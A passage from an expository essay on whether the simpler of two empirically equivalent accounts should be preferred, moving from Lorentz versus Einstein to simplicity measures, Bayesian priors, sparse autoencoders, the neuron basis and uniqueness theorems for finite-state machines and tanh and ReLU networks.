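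Economy here means fewer unexplained assumptions, whereas the textbook argument was about undetectable structure. The saving is also largely hypothetical, because nobody has derived the known particles and forces from waves in such a medium. But the sound worlds do show a risk in the symmetry argument, because observers inside one could reason just as Einstein's supporters do and wrongly conclude that there is no true state of rest.

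### One theory or two?

If Lorentz's and Einstein's theories are the same theory, there is nothing to choose between. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, argues that we can seldom rule this out. Philosophers who want to show that evidence cannot settle which theory is true usually present two theories and prove that they make the same predictions. The proof can be reasonably short only if the theories already have very similar structures, and then they may be two formulations of one theory. In a later paper, which Bradley quotes, Norton applies this to the ether. He writes that physicists decided its state of rest was superfluous, "so that the two theories were really just variants of the same theory".

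Magnus and Frost-Arnold (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, observe that an argument adapted from Norton's would make treating the rivals as variants of one theory the default response to every case of equal predictions. This response can't settle the choice between Lorentz and Einstein, because we can call their theories variants only once we have decided that the rest frame describes nothing real, which Lorentz denied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that merging rivals requires strong assumptions about how theoretical claims get their meaning. If a claim means no more than what it implies for observation, then "the ether is at rest relative to the track" and "the ether is at rest relative to the carriage" mean the same thing, whereas Lorentz would have said that they contradict each other.

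Szabó, in *Lorentz's theory and special relativity are completely identical*, goes further than Norton. He points out that both theories contain the same two sets of variables for a moving system, one for measurements by instruments at rest and one for measurements by instruments moving with the system. For the carriage's length, these give the 240 and 300 metres of the earlier example, and the theories differ only on whether one figure should be called the true length. Szabó considers this a difference of vocabulary, like the difference between two coordinate systems. He adds that contraction is as physical for Einstein as for Lorentz, since a rod set in motion becomes shorter as measured in its original rest frame.

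But the theory that Szabó compares with Einstein's has no ether. He starts from the frame in which the standard rulers and clocks in Paris are at rest, and says in a footnote that the ether is unnecessary. His version leaves out Lorentz's claim that one state of rest is physically privileged. If we put that claim back, Lorentz's theory asserts something that Einstein's does not.

We can also keep much of Lorentz's work without his rest frame. Szabó quotes the physicist John Bell, who compared special relativity to the second law of thermodynamics. We can predict from the second law that entropy will increase, and still study how the motion of molecules brings this about. Similarly, Einstein's postulates imply that a moving rod contracts, and we can still calculate how the forces inside the rod make it contract. In an atom with an electron circling a nucleus, for example, the electric field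 flattens as the atom speeds up, according to Maxwell's equations, and the orbit flattens with it. We don't have to choose between the two accounts, because we can use Einstein's to predict the contraction and Lorentz's to explain how it happens.

Norton's argument does not cover theories whose predictions differ by an amount too small to measure. Pitts (2011) discusses several in *Permanent Underdetermination from Approximate Empirical Equivalence in Field Theory*. For example, the photon has no mass in Maxwell's theory but has some in Alexandre Proca's version, and a small enough mass brings Proca's predictions as close to Maxwell's as one likes. These cannot be two formulations of one theory, because their predictions differ. The simplicity of zero does not show that the photon's mass is zero. Physicists also tended to neglect the possibility that neutrinos have mass, and they now accept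 that neutrinos do. Choosing zero because it is simplest would be the wider use of the razor that Gibbs warns against, where the theories differ in what they predict.

### Evidence that neither theory predicts

Acuña argues that evidence favours Einstein's theory even though Lorentz's makes the same predictions. He relies on the philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin's point that evidence can support a claim without following from it. Seeing a black crow is some evidence that an unseen crow is also black, although neither crow's colour follows from the other's. Similarly, a theory can gain support from its links to other theories that have their own evidence.

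Special relativity has such a link to general relativity, which reduces to it where gravity is negligible. In 1915 Einstein used the general theory to explain why Mercury's orbit turns by 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. This may be evidence of the kind Acuña needs, provided no equally good theory of gravity has a preferred state of rest. Szabó cites work by Lajos Jánossy that extends Lorentz's approach to gravity. If such an extension matched all the predictions of general relativity, the evidence would again support both sides.

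In 1973 the philosopher Elie Zahar made the related argument that Einstein's research programme was the better guide to new discoveries, and that Mercury's orbit eventually proved it. Janssen replies that Einstein changed his methods too often on the way to general relativity for special and general relativity to count as one programme. He also shows that Lorentz used his own transformations productively. In 1895 Lorentz derived how much moving matter drags light along with it, by a method mathematically equivalent to one for which Max Laue became known in 1907. In 1899 he derived the same correction to Newton's second law that Planck published in 1906. In Janssen's view, the coincidence between forces already made Einstein's interpretation the rational choice, and Mercury's orbit played no part in that.

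### How strong is the preference?

Jimenez, Peña Garay and colleagues (2026), in *The Coherence Principle*, put a number on it. When two theories predict the same data, the data cannot change the odds between them, so everything depends on the odds one starts with. To set these, they list the general rules that experiments had confirmed by the time in question. They then count the rules that each theory breaks without independent justification. A theory that breaks C rules gets a weight proportional to

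e^(−αC)

where α determines how much each broken rule matters. They set it to 1.

For 1905, the paper counts the principle of relativity as a confirmed rule. Lorentz's theory breaks it by having a preferred state of rest, even though nobody can detect the violation, while Einstein's theory breaks no confirmed rule. The odds in Einstein's favour are therefore e, or about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73 per cent. The paper also allows a bonus when a theory explains a rule rather than merely satisfies it. Einstein's theory gets this bonus because it explains why the laws share the Lorentz symmetry, much the same advantage that Janssen describes. With the bonus, the odds rise to about 7 to 1.

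Neither figure is near certainty, and the first is less informative than it looks. Jimenez and colleagues base the range of α on past disputes. If the theory that broke a rule turned out to be right in a fraction f of them, α is the logarithm of (1 − f)/f. The odds against a theory that breaks one rule are therefore (1 − f)/f, which restates how often such theories have lost. The paper estimates f at 0.2 to 0.4, which gives odds between 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1.

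The choice of rules makes an even larger difference. When the same paper compares Newton's theory of gravity with general relativity, it includes absolute time and simultaneity among the rules physicists had confirmed by about 1900. If that rule were also on the 1905 list, Einstein's theory would break one rule too, and without the bonus the odds would be even.

Jimenez and colleagues distinguish their principle from Occam's razor, and their example of Wolfgang Pauli's neutrino shows why. By 1930 physicists knew that energy seemed to go missing in a kind of radioactive decay. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up the conservation of energy in individual decays, while Pauli proposed that an unknown particle carried the energy away. Occam's razor, if it counts entities, favours Bohr because he needed no new particle. Jimenez and colleagues' principle counts broken rules instead, and favours Pauli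 by odds of about 20 to 1. Experimenters detected the neutrino in 1956. Lorentz's rest frame violates both principles, so the choice of Einstein's theory cannot show which principle decided it.

### Why physicists accepted relativity

In *Why was Relativity Accepted?*, Brush (1999) reviewed what historians have found about physicists' reasons for accepting relativity. A few leading scientists adopted special relativity early, for reasons he calls aesthetic and mathematical. Their enthusiasm persuaded others to work on the theory and apply it to current problems in atomic physics, and by 1910 many German physicists had accepted it. In 1919 British astronomers observed that the Sun's gravity bends starlight, as general relativity predicts. After that, physicists everywhere had to take the general theory seriously.

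The early enthusiasm comes closest to Occam's razor, but only loosely resembles it. Brush's aesthetic and mathematical reasons include elegance, beauty and the conviction that a theory expresses a necessary truth about nature. Einstein said in a 1933 lecture that nature realises the simplest conceivable mathematical ideas, but he opened his 1905 paper by complaining that electrodynamics gave two explanations of one effect, that of a magnet and a conductor in relative motion. Many physicists also objected that Lorentz had introduced contraction to save his theory, whereas Einstein derived it from general postulates. This objection concerns explanation more than the number of things in the theory.

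The experiments on fast electrons had little effect on the acceptance of special relativity. Brush suggests this may be because physicists thought the experiments could not distinguish Einstein's theory from Lorentz's. The Kennedy–Thorndike experiment, which showed that length contraction alone could not explain the observations, came in 1932, after most physicists had made up their minds.

Personal and social factors also had some influence. Among 135 scientists whose views on special relativity before 1930 are known, Frank Sulloway found that those who were younger, more politically liberal or had older siblings were more likely to support it. Stanley Goldberg found that British physicists held on to the ether long after their German colleagues had begun to accept relativity. Brush sees little evidence that such factors determined the outcome, but he thinks the prestige and resources of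 relativity's supporters helped it at the start.

The usefulness of Einstein's theory mattered more as time went on. Arnold Sommerfeld applied it to the orbits of electrons in atoms, and in 1916 Friedrich Paschen's measurements of the light from atoms agreed with his calculations. Paul Dirac later found an equation for the electron that satisfied both relativity and quantum mechanics. It implied that the electron has a positively charged counterpart, the positron, which Carl Anderson discovered in 1932. A believer in the ether could have used the same equations, so neither success refutes Lorentz. But physicists who accepted Einstein's theory had a reason to require Lorentz symmetry of any new law, while a follower of Lorentz could only assume that the next law would have it.

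## Why should the simpler of two equally predictive accounts be the true one?

Philosophers and statisticians have good reasons to prefer simple accounts, but most of those reasons apply only when the accounts predict different things. If two accounts predict exactly the same data, a preference for the simpler one has to come from what we believed before seeing any data. It also depends on how we measure simplicity, which for a neural network partly means deciding which parts of the network an explanation should describe.

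### Three measures of simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities an explanation posits. Conciseness is the explanation's description length, the number of bits needed to write it down in a stated language. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. On each measure, a lower number means a simpler explanation.

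The three can disagree. Suppose a network has ten inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Two accounts fit its behaviour perfectly. In one, the network contains a single component, a table with the right output for each of the 1,024 input combinations. In the other, it contains a chain of nine XOR units, where the first unit combines two inputs and each later unit combines the previous unit's result with one more input.

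- Parsimony favours the table, which is one component against nine.
- Description length favours the chain. The table takes 1,024 bits, one for each answer. For each unit in the chain, 4 bits are enough to say which of the 16 possible functions of two binary inputs it computes, and 5 bits to identify each of its two sources. That makes 14 bits per unit, or 126 for the chain.
- Kolmogorov complexity hardly separates them. A short program can fill in the table by counting the ones in every number from 0 to 1,023, and another short program can write out the wiring of the chain.

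Parsimony gives an odd result here because it counts a table with a thousand entries as one entity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this weakness and add that it isn't always clear what counts as an entity. The drawback of Kolmogorov complexity is that no procedure can calculate it for every object. One can find a short program but usually can't prove that no shorter one exists.

Scientists have had the same problem with real cases. In *Ockham's Razors* (2015), which Velasco reviewed for the journal *Mind*, the philosopher Elliott Sober discusses whether chimpanzees form beliefs about what others see. Experimenters can observe a chimpanzee's surroundings and behaviour, but not the mental steps in between, so Sober calls the problem "black-box inference". Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued that chimpanzees might predict behaviour directly from what they observe, which makes beliefs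 about other minds an unnecessary extra step. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call replied that such beliefs explain many experiments at once, whereas the alternative needs a new explanation for each. Velasco points out that both arguments can look like appeals to simplicity. Sober proposed a new kind of experiment.

### Simplicity in the prior

Bayes' rule says how evidence E should change the odds between a simple account S and a complex account C:

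P(S | E) / P(C | E) = [P(E | S) / P(E | C)] × [P(S) / P(C)]

The last factor is the prior odds, or how probable we thought the two accounts were relative to each other before seeing E. The middle factor compares how probable E is under each account. If each possible observation has the same probability under both accounts, this factor is always 1 and the odds don't change.

A prior can favour simplicity by giving an account of L bits a probability proportional to 2^(−L). If S is 10 bits shorter than C, the odds in its favour are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. These odds come entirely from the prior, so they were the same before anyone looked at the network.

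In the example of the ten inputs, this choice could greatly change the odds. The chain is 898 bits shorter than the table, so the prior favours it by about 10²⁷⁰ to 1. If we use the length of the shortest program instead, the odds might be close to even.

One argument for such a prior is that if someone wrote a program by tossing a coin for each bit, any particular program of L bits would have probability 2^(−L). The prior would therefore suit a world, or a network, that came about in a similar way. We would need to study training itself, rather than rely on the prior, to find out whether it resembles such a process.

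Another argument is that probabilities have to add up to 1. If there are infinitely many possible accounts, they can't all be equally probable, and sufficiently complex ones must have very low probabilities. In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler equations higher prior probabilities. But the argument only constrains the list as a whole, so a 136-bit account could still be more probable than a particular 126-bit one.

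Karl Popper objected that simpler theories are often less probable. Every straight line, y = a + bx, is also a case of y = a + bx + cx², with c equal to zero, so the claim that some equation of the second form is true must be at least as probable as the claim that some straight line is. According to Velasco, Sober agrees with Popper. Comparing straight lines only with curves whose c is not zero avoids the problem, since these exclude each other. "The network is A" and "the network is B" also exclude each other, so Popper's objection doesn't apply to them. But this doesn't establish how probable each one is. Fleig-Goldstein, in *Jeffreys's Simplicity Postulate and subsequent discussion*, notes that first priors contain no empirical assumptions, so observation cannot justify them.

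### Simplicity and better predictions

Sober rejects the idea that simpler theories are always more probable to begin with, and offers two other justifications for the razor. Steel (2016) explains both in *Ockham's Razors*, a review of Sober's book of the same title.

One answer relies on likelihood, the probability an account gives the evidence. Evidence favours account S over account C if P(E | S) is greater than P(E | C). Simple accounts often do well by this standard because they allow fewer possible outcomes. Suppose S predicts that a dial will read 37, while C predicts only that it will show a whole number from 1 to 100, with each equally likely. If the dial reads 37, the evidence favours S by 100 to 1. Bayesian statisticians call C's penalty for flexibility an Occam factor.

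Lorentz's theory has an adjustable quantity that Einstein's lacks, the velocity of the ether relative to the Earth. The Occam factor penalises a theory for spreading its probability over different outcomes. The ether's velocity makes no difference to the outcomes, so Lorentz's theory isn't penalised for including it.

Janssen's argument about the coincidence between forces does work through likelihood if Lorentz's theory leaves open whether each force obeys the Lorentz transformations. But if a follower of Lorentz adds the assumption that every force does, both theories predict the agreement between forces. Anyone who still finds that agreement suspicious has to argue that the added assumption was improbable, which is a claim about its prior probability.

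Sober's other justification comes from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. Suppose ten measurements lie near a straight line. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass through all ten points, but only by fitting their accidental errors, so it will probably predict the next point badly. This is called overfitting. Akaike's formula estimates how well a model will predict new data. It takes the logarithm of the probability that the model's best-fitting version gives to the existing data, then subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. Belot (2016), in *Sober as a Judge*, questions whether the good long-run behaviour of such methods is enough to show that parsimony matters.

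The method estimates predictive accuracy, and accounts with identical predictions are equally accurate. Someone who applied the formula mechanically would still subtract a point for the ether's velocity, but the subtraction is meant to correct for overfitting, which a quantity that changes no prediction cannot cause.

Both methods become relevant if two accounts agree only on the inputs researchers have tried so far, but in that case it is usually easier to run the network on new inputs.

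### Leaving something out or denying it

Sober distinguishes two forms of the razor that apply when the evidence does not show whether something exists. One can either suspend judgement, as an agnostic does about God (the razor of silence), or conclude that it does not exist, as an atheist does (the razor of denial).

Sober argues that silence about a claim is easy to justify, because adding a claim to a theory can never make the whole more probable. For example, a physicist might give the equations of special relativity a 90 per cent chance of being right and think that, if they are, there is a 30 per cent chance of an ether with a true state of rest. The equations then have a probability of 27 per cent combined with the claim that this ether exists, and 63 per cent combined with the claim that it doesn't. If the physicist had instead put the chance of an ether at 80 per cent, these figures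 would be 72 and 18 per cent. In both cases the equations alone keep their probability of 90 per cent, but whether denying the ether is more probable than asserting it depends on what the physicist already thought.

Velasco doubts that even silence about the ether can be justified so simply. The equations alone do not compete with the equations plus the ether, because anyone who believes the longer claim also believes the shorter one. And dropping any belief makes the rest more likely to all be true, so the argument would count against believing almost anything. Withholding belief is also not always reasonable. Someone who holds one ticket in a large, fair lottery should believe, even before the draw, that it will lose. Velasco also believes there is an ant within 100 feet of his front door, although he is at his office and can't check. In both cases, background knowledge justifies a belief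 that current evidence does not settle.

The distinction matters for the sealed box that computes XOR. A physicist can drop the ether's state of rest and still use the equations without deciding whether the ether exists. But network B is not network A with something removed, so anyone who chooses B denies A. Staying silent about which network is in the box would mean saying only that it computes XOR, which gives no account of the mechanism. Staying silent is more useful when two accounts differ only in that one includes a part that does nothing, such as a component whose output nothing else uses.

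### Simplicity as a guide to inquiry

In his online notes *Occam's Razor* (2016), the statistician Cosma Shalizi accepts that people prefer simple theories but doubts that this preference has much merit. The hope that simpler theories are more likely to be true, he writes, "seems flat-out contradicted by experience".

Shalizi likes the philosopher Kevin Kelly's defence of the razor as a strategy for finding the truth. Someone who always holds the simplest theory compatible with the evidence, and moves to a more complex one only when the evidence requires it, should reach the truth sooner than someone who starts with needless complications. This doesn't require the world to be simple. Shalizi isn't yet convinced by how Kelly and his collaborators define "complexity" and "faster" in their theorems, though he expects them to solve this. Steel adds that work to extend the approach to statistical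 predictions is still in progress, but criticises Sober for dismissing the approach so quickly.

Kelly's strategy depends on evidence that can eventually show a choice was wrong. If two theories always predict the same data, someone who starts with the wrong one will never have a reason to abandon it. But researchers can often look inside a network, and then the strategy gives them a reason to test the simplest account first, even if they don't believe it.

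### Simple in which language?

Description length always depends on the language in which one writes the description. The two XOR networks are a good example. As a logical formula, "at least one but not both" takes four operations:

(x₁ or x₂) and not (x₁ and x₂)

"The first without the second, or the second without the first" takes five:

(x₁ and not x₂) or (x₂ and not x₁)

By this count A is simpler. But if we list each network's non-zero weights and biases, A needs seven numbers and B needs six, so B is simpler. And if the language has a symbol for absolute value, B becomes |x₁ − x₂|, which is shorter still.

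For Kolmogorov complexity, a theorem limits how much the language can matter. Take any two general-purpose programming languages, and let K₁(x) and K₂(x) be the lengths of the shortest programs that produce an object x in each. Then

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c

where c depends on the two languages but not on x. The reason is that one can write an interpreter for the first language in the second. Any program in the first language will then run in the second with the interpreter placed in front of it, which adds the same number of bits every time.

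The constant c can easily be thousands of bits, so an account that is 10 bits shorter in one language may be longer in another, and the odds of 1,024 to 1 would then reverse. Enough evidence can outweigh a fixed constant when theories make different predictions. But evidence does not favour either of two theories that make the same predictions, so the constant matters just as much however much evidence there is.

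### Choosing the units of a network

A mechanistic account has to refer to parts of a network, so its language depends on which parts it treats as basic. Hidden units, which researchers often call neurons, are an obvious choice, but many of them seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons.

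Researchers began using sparse autoencoders to separate these patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained on the activations of the first. It converts each set of activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero, then rebuilds the original activations by adding up one fixed pattern for each active feature. It is trained to rebuild them accurately while keeping few features active at a time, a property called sparsity. Researchers hoped that each feature would stand for one understandable concept, and they treated sparsity as a measure of simplicity.

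Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed description length instead. To send someone the active features for one token (a word or part of a word), one has to say which features are active and how strongly. If there are D features in total, L₀ of them are active, and each strength takes B bits, this requires at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits

The paper applied this to one layer of GPT-2, with 7 bits for each strength. The table compares the layer's raw activations, a published sparse autoencoder, and an extreme case with a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. The figure for the extreme case follows from the formula.

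| Description of the activations | Active numbers per token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| One feature for every possible text | 1 | about 2,006 |
| Sparse autoencoder with 25,000 features | 65 | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 | 5,376 |

The extreme case, a list of every possible text, ranks first by sparsity even though it explains nothing, while the sparse autoencoder ranks first by description length. The comparison is not quite fair, because the autoencoder's reconstruction captures only 93 per cent of the variation in the activations, and the other two descriptions lose nothing.

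The figures also leave out the bits needed to send the patterns themselves, on the grounds that one sends them only once. The sparse autoencoder has 25,000 patterns of 768 numbers each, which comes to about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number. It saves 3,971 bits per token compared with the raw activations, so it becomes the shorter description only after about 39,000 tokens. Which description is simpler therefore depends on how much behaviour one wants to explain.

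Ayonrinde and colleagues also give an example in which the two descriptions are equally accurate. Suppose activations contain two patterns, each of which is present or absent. One autoencoder has a feature for each pattern. Another has three features: one for the first pattern alone, one for the second alone, and one for both together. If each pattern is present half the time, independently of the other, the three-feature version is sparser, with an average of 0.75 active features rather than 1. But its description is longer, at 2.43 bits rather than 2.00.

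Even this result depends on the code. The paper counts the bits for each feature separately, so that people can understand each feature without considering the others. No two of the three features are ever active together, and a code that used this fact would need exactly 2 bits for either version, since both describe the same four equally likely cases.

In a test on handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest autoencoder learned features that resembled whole digits, and the least sparse learned small fragments. The one with the shortest description learned strokes that many digits share, which the researchers considered the most meaningful features. This is evidence that description length can help people find useful parts, though a particular network need not divide up digits in the same way.

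In late 2026, several researchers argued for a return to neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if one counts their positive and negative activations separately. He argues that researchers had misread the standard examples of superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he found that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both contain. The same summary reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis and says the percentage depends on what one counts as "one thing".

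In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a related model. For each piece of text, they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the parts of the network they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Using short written descriptions of what a neuron does, another model predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage.

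Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once to a model's output in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. The neuron seems to have two functions if we describe what activates it, but only one if we describe its effect on the output.

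Other results are less favourable to neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, and in Google's Gemma 3 family this share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the absolute number of neurons still rises with size, by a factor of roughly 20 between the smallest Gemma 3 model and the largest. In AlexNet, an older image model, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on patterns across many neurons.

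Such a pattern need not have one fixed meaning either. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single pattern that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly one adds it to the activations.

Neurons have one advantage that doesn't depend on simplicity. A network applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, so neurons are a real division in the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features depend on how someone trained it. That is a reason to include neurons in the language, but it doesn't show that the shortest account in that language is true.

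### Simplicity among other virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity as one of many explanatory virtues, by which they mean properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw their list from several traditions in the philosophy of science. To qualify as mechanistic at all, an explanation must be about the model itself, refer to real parts of it, give a continuous chain of causes, and make testable predictions. They then compare explanations by these virtues:

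| Virtue | What it means |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation makes the existing data probable |
| Descriptiveness | It does so for each observation on its own |
| Co-explanation | It also accounts for how the observations fit together |
| Precision | Its predictions rule out many possible outcomes |
| Power | They do so for individual observations |
| Unification | They connect many different observations |
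| Prior | It is probable given what we already know |
| Consistency | It does not contradict itself |
| Simplicity | It has few entities, a short description or a short program |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts data that were not available when someone devised it |
| Falsifiability | Tests could show that it is wrong |
| Being hard to vary | Small changes to it make it worse |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles |

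Most of these virtues cannot separate two behaviourally equivalent accounts if the only data are outputs. Accuracy, precision, fruitfulness and the four virtues derived from accuracy and precision all depend on the probabilities that an explanation gives to data, which are the same for both accounts. The accounts are also equally open to refutation. The criteria that could still separate them are the prior, consistency, simplicity, lawfulness and being hard to vary.

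Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues of a good explanation. They reject the complete record of a network's calculations because it compresses nothing. It also lacks the other two virtues, since it predicts nothing new and small changes to individual weights usually don't make it noticeably worse. But the complete record is true, so its failure as an explanation is no evidence that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. They rely mainly on other philosophers' work for that claim, and they say that finding the right measure of simplicity for interpretability is still an open problem.

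Being hard to vary has a precise definition in the paper. An explanation has this virtue if no small edit to it would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity

An account with a part that does nothing fails this test, because deleting the part reduces complexity without affecting accuracy. The test therefore rules out some of what the symmetry argument rules out in Lorentz's theory. But it compares an explanation only with slightly altered versions of itself, so two very different explanations can both pass. The formulas for networks A and B both pass, for example, because deleting any one term from either formula stops it from computing XOR.

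Fruitfulness is more useful once researchers collect other kinds of data. When both inputs of the XOR networks are on, for example, A's hidden units have activations of 2 and 1, and B's are both 0. If an account of the sealed box correctly predicted the activations inside it before anyone had measured them, that would support the account in a way that its length could not. Neurons have been fruitful in a more practical way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to steer models about as well as trained methods do, and to detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

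## Is there a single simplest explanation that fits a network's behaviour?

Choosing an explanation by its simplicity requires one that is simpler than all the others. Mathematicians have proved that a single simplest explanation exists for certain kinds of machine, including some neural networks, if the explanation has to match the machine on every possible input. Interpretability researchers usually ask for a match on only a limited set of inputs. Exhaustive searches of small networks using this looser requirement have found thousands of explanations that fit perfectly, and some of them tie for the simplest.

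### Finite-state machines

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states. It reads symbols one at a time, and each symbol moves it to a state that determines its output. Suppose a machine reads zeros and ones and turns on a light whenever it has read an odd number of ones. Two states, "even" and "odd", are enough, and each 1 switches the machine between them. A machine with four states can do the same by counting ones in a cycle (0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0), with the light on in states 1 and 3. Someone who sees only the light can never tell the two machines apart.

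The smallest machine with this behaviour is unique, apart from the names of its states. This follows from a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s. Two input histories are equivalent if every possible continuation produces the same outputs after both. Here "1" and "111" are equivalent, but "1" and "11" are not. A correct machine must be in different states after two histories that are not equivalent, because from the same state it would produce the same outputs for every continuation. It therefore needs at least one state for each class of equivalent histories. If it has exactly one state per class, the behaviour determines everything about it except the state names, because the class of the history so far and the next symbol together determine the next class.

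Moore (1956), in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, had already studied what an experimenter can learn about such a machine by choosing its inputs and watching its outputs. He proved that every machine that can get from any state to any other has a unique smallest equivalent. He also proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine completely, because some other machine would give the same results and differ only in a later test.

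The two-state account is also true of the four-state counter, though incomplete. States 0 and 2 both correspond to "even", and states 1 and 3 to "odd". In general, every state that a machine can reach corresponds to exactly one state of the smallest equivalent machine. Someone who says that the counter keeps track of odd and even is therefore right about its inside, and would be wrong only if they added that it has just two states. In Sober's terms, they would then be denying the extra states rather than staying silent about them.

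Uniqueness also depends on which machines are allowed. A nondeterministic machine can have several possible moves for the same symbol, and it accepts an input if at least one sequence of moves ends in an accepting state. Consider the task of accepting only two-letter words made of different letters from a, b and c. In one machine, the state after the first letter records that letter, and either of the other two letters then leads to acceptance. In another, that state records a possible last letter, different from the first, and only that letter leads to acceptance. Both machines have five states and nine arrows between states, and no machine with fewer states can do this task. The arrows are arranged differently, but neither machine is simpler by these counts.

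### Networks of tanh units

Some networks use the function tanh where the earlier examples used ReLU. It is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, with tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). A network with one input, one output and a single hidden layer of n such units computes

f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₙ tanh(bₙx + cₙ)

Two kinds of change clearly leave f as it is. One can reorder the units, and one can flip the signs of a, b and c together for any unit, because the minus signs cancel. In 1992 the mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved that there are no others, as long as the network has no redundant units. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, lists the ways a unit can be redundant:

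- Its outgoing weight a is zero, so it has no effect.
- Its incoming weight b is zero, so it only adds a constant.
- Its b and c are the same as another unit's, so the two can merge.
- Its b and c are exactly the negatives of another unit's, so again the two can merge.

A network without redundant units is the smallest one that computes its function. If it has ten hidden units, about 3.7 billion networks of the same size compute that function, but they differ only in the order of their units and the signs of some weights.

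Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, give an elementary proof. The idea is to let x be a complex number. The function tanh(z) then becomes infinite at certain points, called poles, which are ±iπ/2, ±3iπ/2 and so on. A unit with weight b and bias c has its poles at

x = (−c + iπ(k + ½)) / b, for every whole number k

These points lie on a vertical line in the complex plane, spaced π/|b| apart. The spacing determines the size of b, the position of the line then determines c, and the strength of the poles, a/b, determines a. The only remaining ambiguity is that the signs of all three can be flipped together.

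Different units can share some poles, but the steepest unit, the one with the largest |b|, always has infinitely many that no other unit shares, because its poles are the most closely spaced. For example, tanh(3x) has a pole wherever tanh(x) has one, but it also has poles at iπ/6 and 5iπ/6, where tanh(x) has none. If two networks compute the same function, their difference is zero everywhere and so has no poles, which means every pole in one network must cancel against a pole in the other. Only a matching unit can cancel the poles of the steepest unit. Removing that pair and repeating the argument with the next steepest unit eventually gives every unit a partner.

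The theorem applies even if the two networks are only known to agree exactly on a short interval of inputs, because they then agree everywhere. With several inputs, agreement on any small region is enough, but agreement on a finite list of inputs is not. A tanh network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output has nine weights and biases, and the four outputs of XOR impose only four conditions on them. That typically leaves five numbers free to vary, so the theorem doesn't identify the network in a sealed box that accepts only zeros and ones.

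Measured outputs agree only approximately, and Bioli and colleagues extend the theorem towards this case. If networks of a fixed size approach the function of a network without redundant units, their weights must also approach that network's weights, apart from the order of the units and the signs of the weights. The result is qualitative, so it gives no figure for how close the outputs have to be.

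Charles Fefferman and Scott Markel proved in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (1993) that uniqueness also holds for deeper tanh networks whose weights avoid certain coincidences, such as ratios that equal simple fractions. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) report in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* that a later proof covers tanh networks of any architecture.

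### Relabellings and the ether's state of rest

The order and signs of hidden units are the closest match in a network to the ether's state of rest. Changing that state of rest gives another version of Lorentz's theory with the same predictions, and flipping the signs of a hidden unit gives another network with the same outputs. In both cases all the versions are equally simple, so it would be pointless to look for the simplest one. Einstein's theory leaves out the ether's velocity altogether. We can likewise describe a hidden unit by which inputs it separates, without saying whether it marks them with positive or negative numbers.

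The match is not perfect, because the order and signs of a real network's units are stored in a computer, where anyone with access can read them. They are unnecessary only for explaining how the network gets from inputs to outputs.

ReLU networks have a freedom that resembles Lorentz's even more closely. For any positive number λ, ReLU(λz) = λ·ReLU(z). As *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) explains, one can therefore multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by λ and divide its outgoing weights by λ without changing the network's output. Each unit then has one version for every positive number, much as Lorentz's theory has one for every velocity below that of light. The two linear chains from earlier, with weights 2 and 3 and weights 1 and 6, differ by such a rescaling. Rescaling an activation amounts to changing its unit of measurement,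 like switching from feet to metres.

### Two smallest ReLU networks

ReLU networks also have equivalents that are more than relabellings. Zhang and Bölcskei give this example, which holds for every real number x:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

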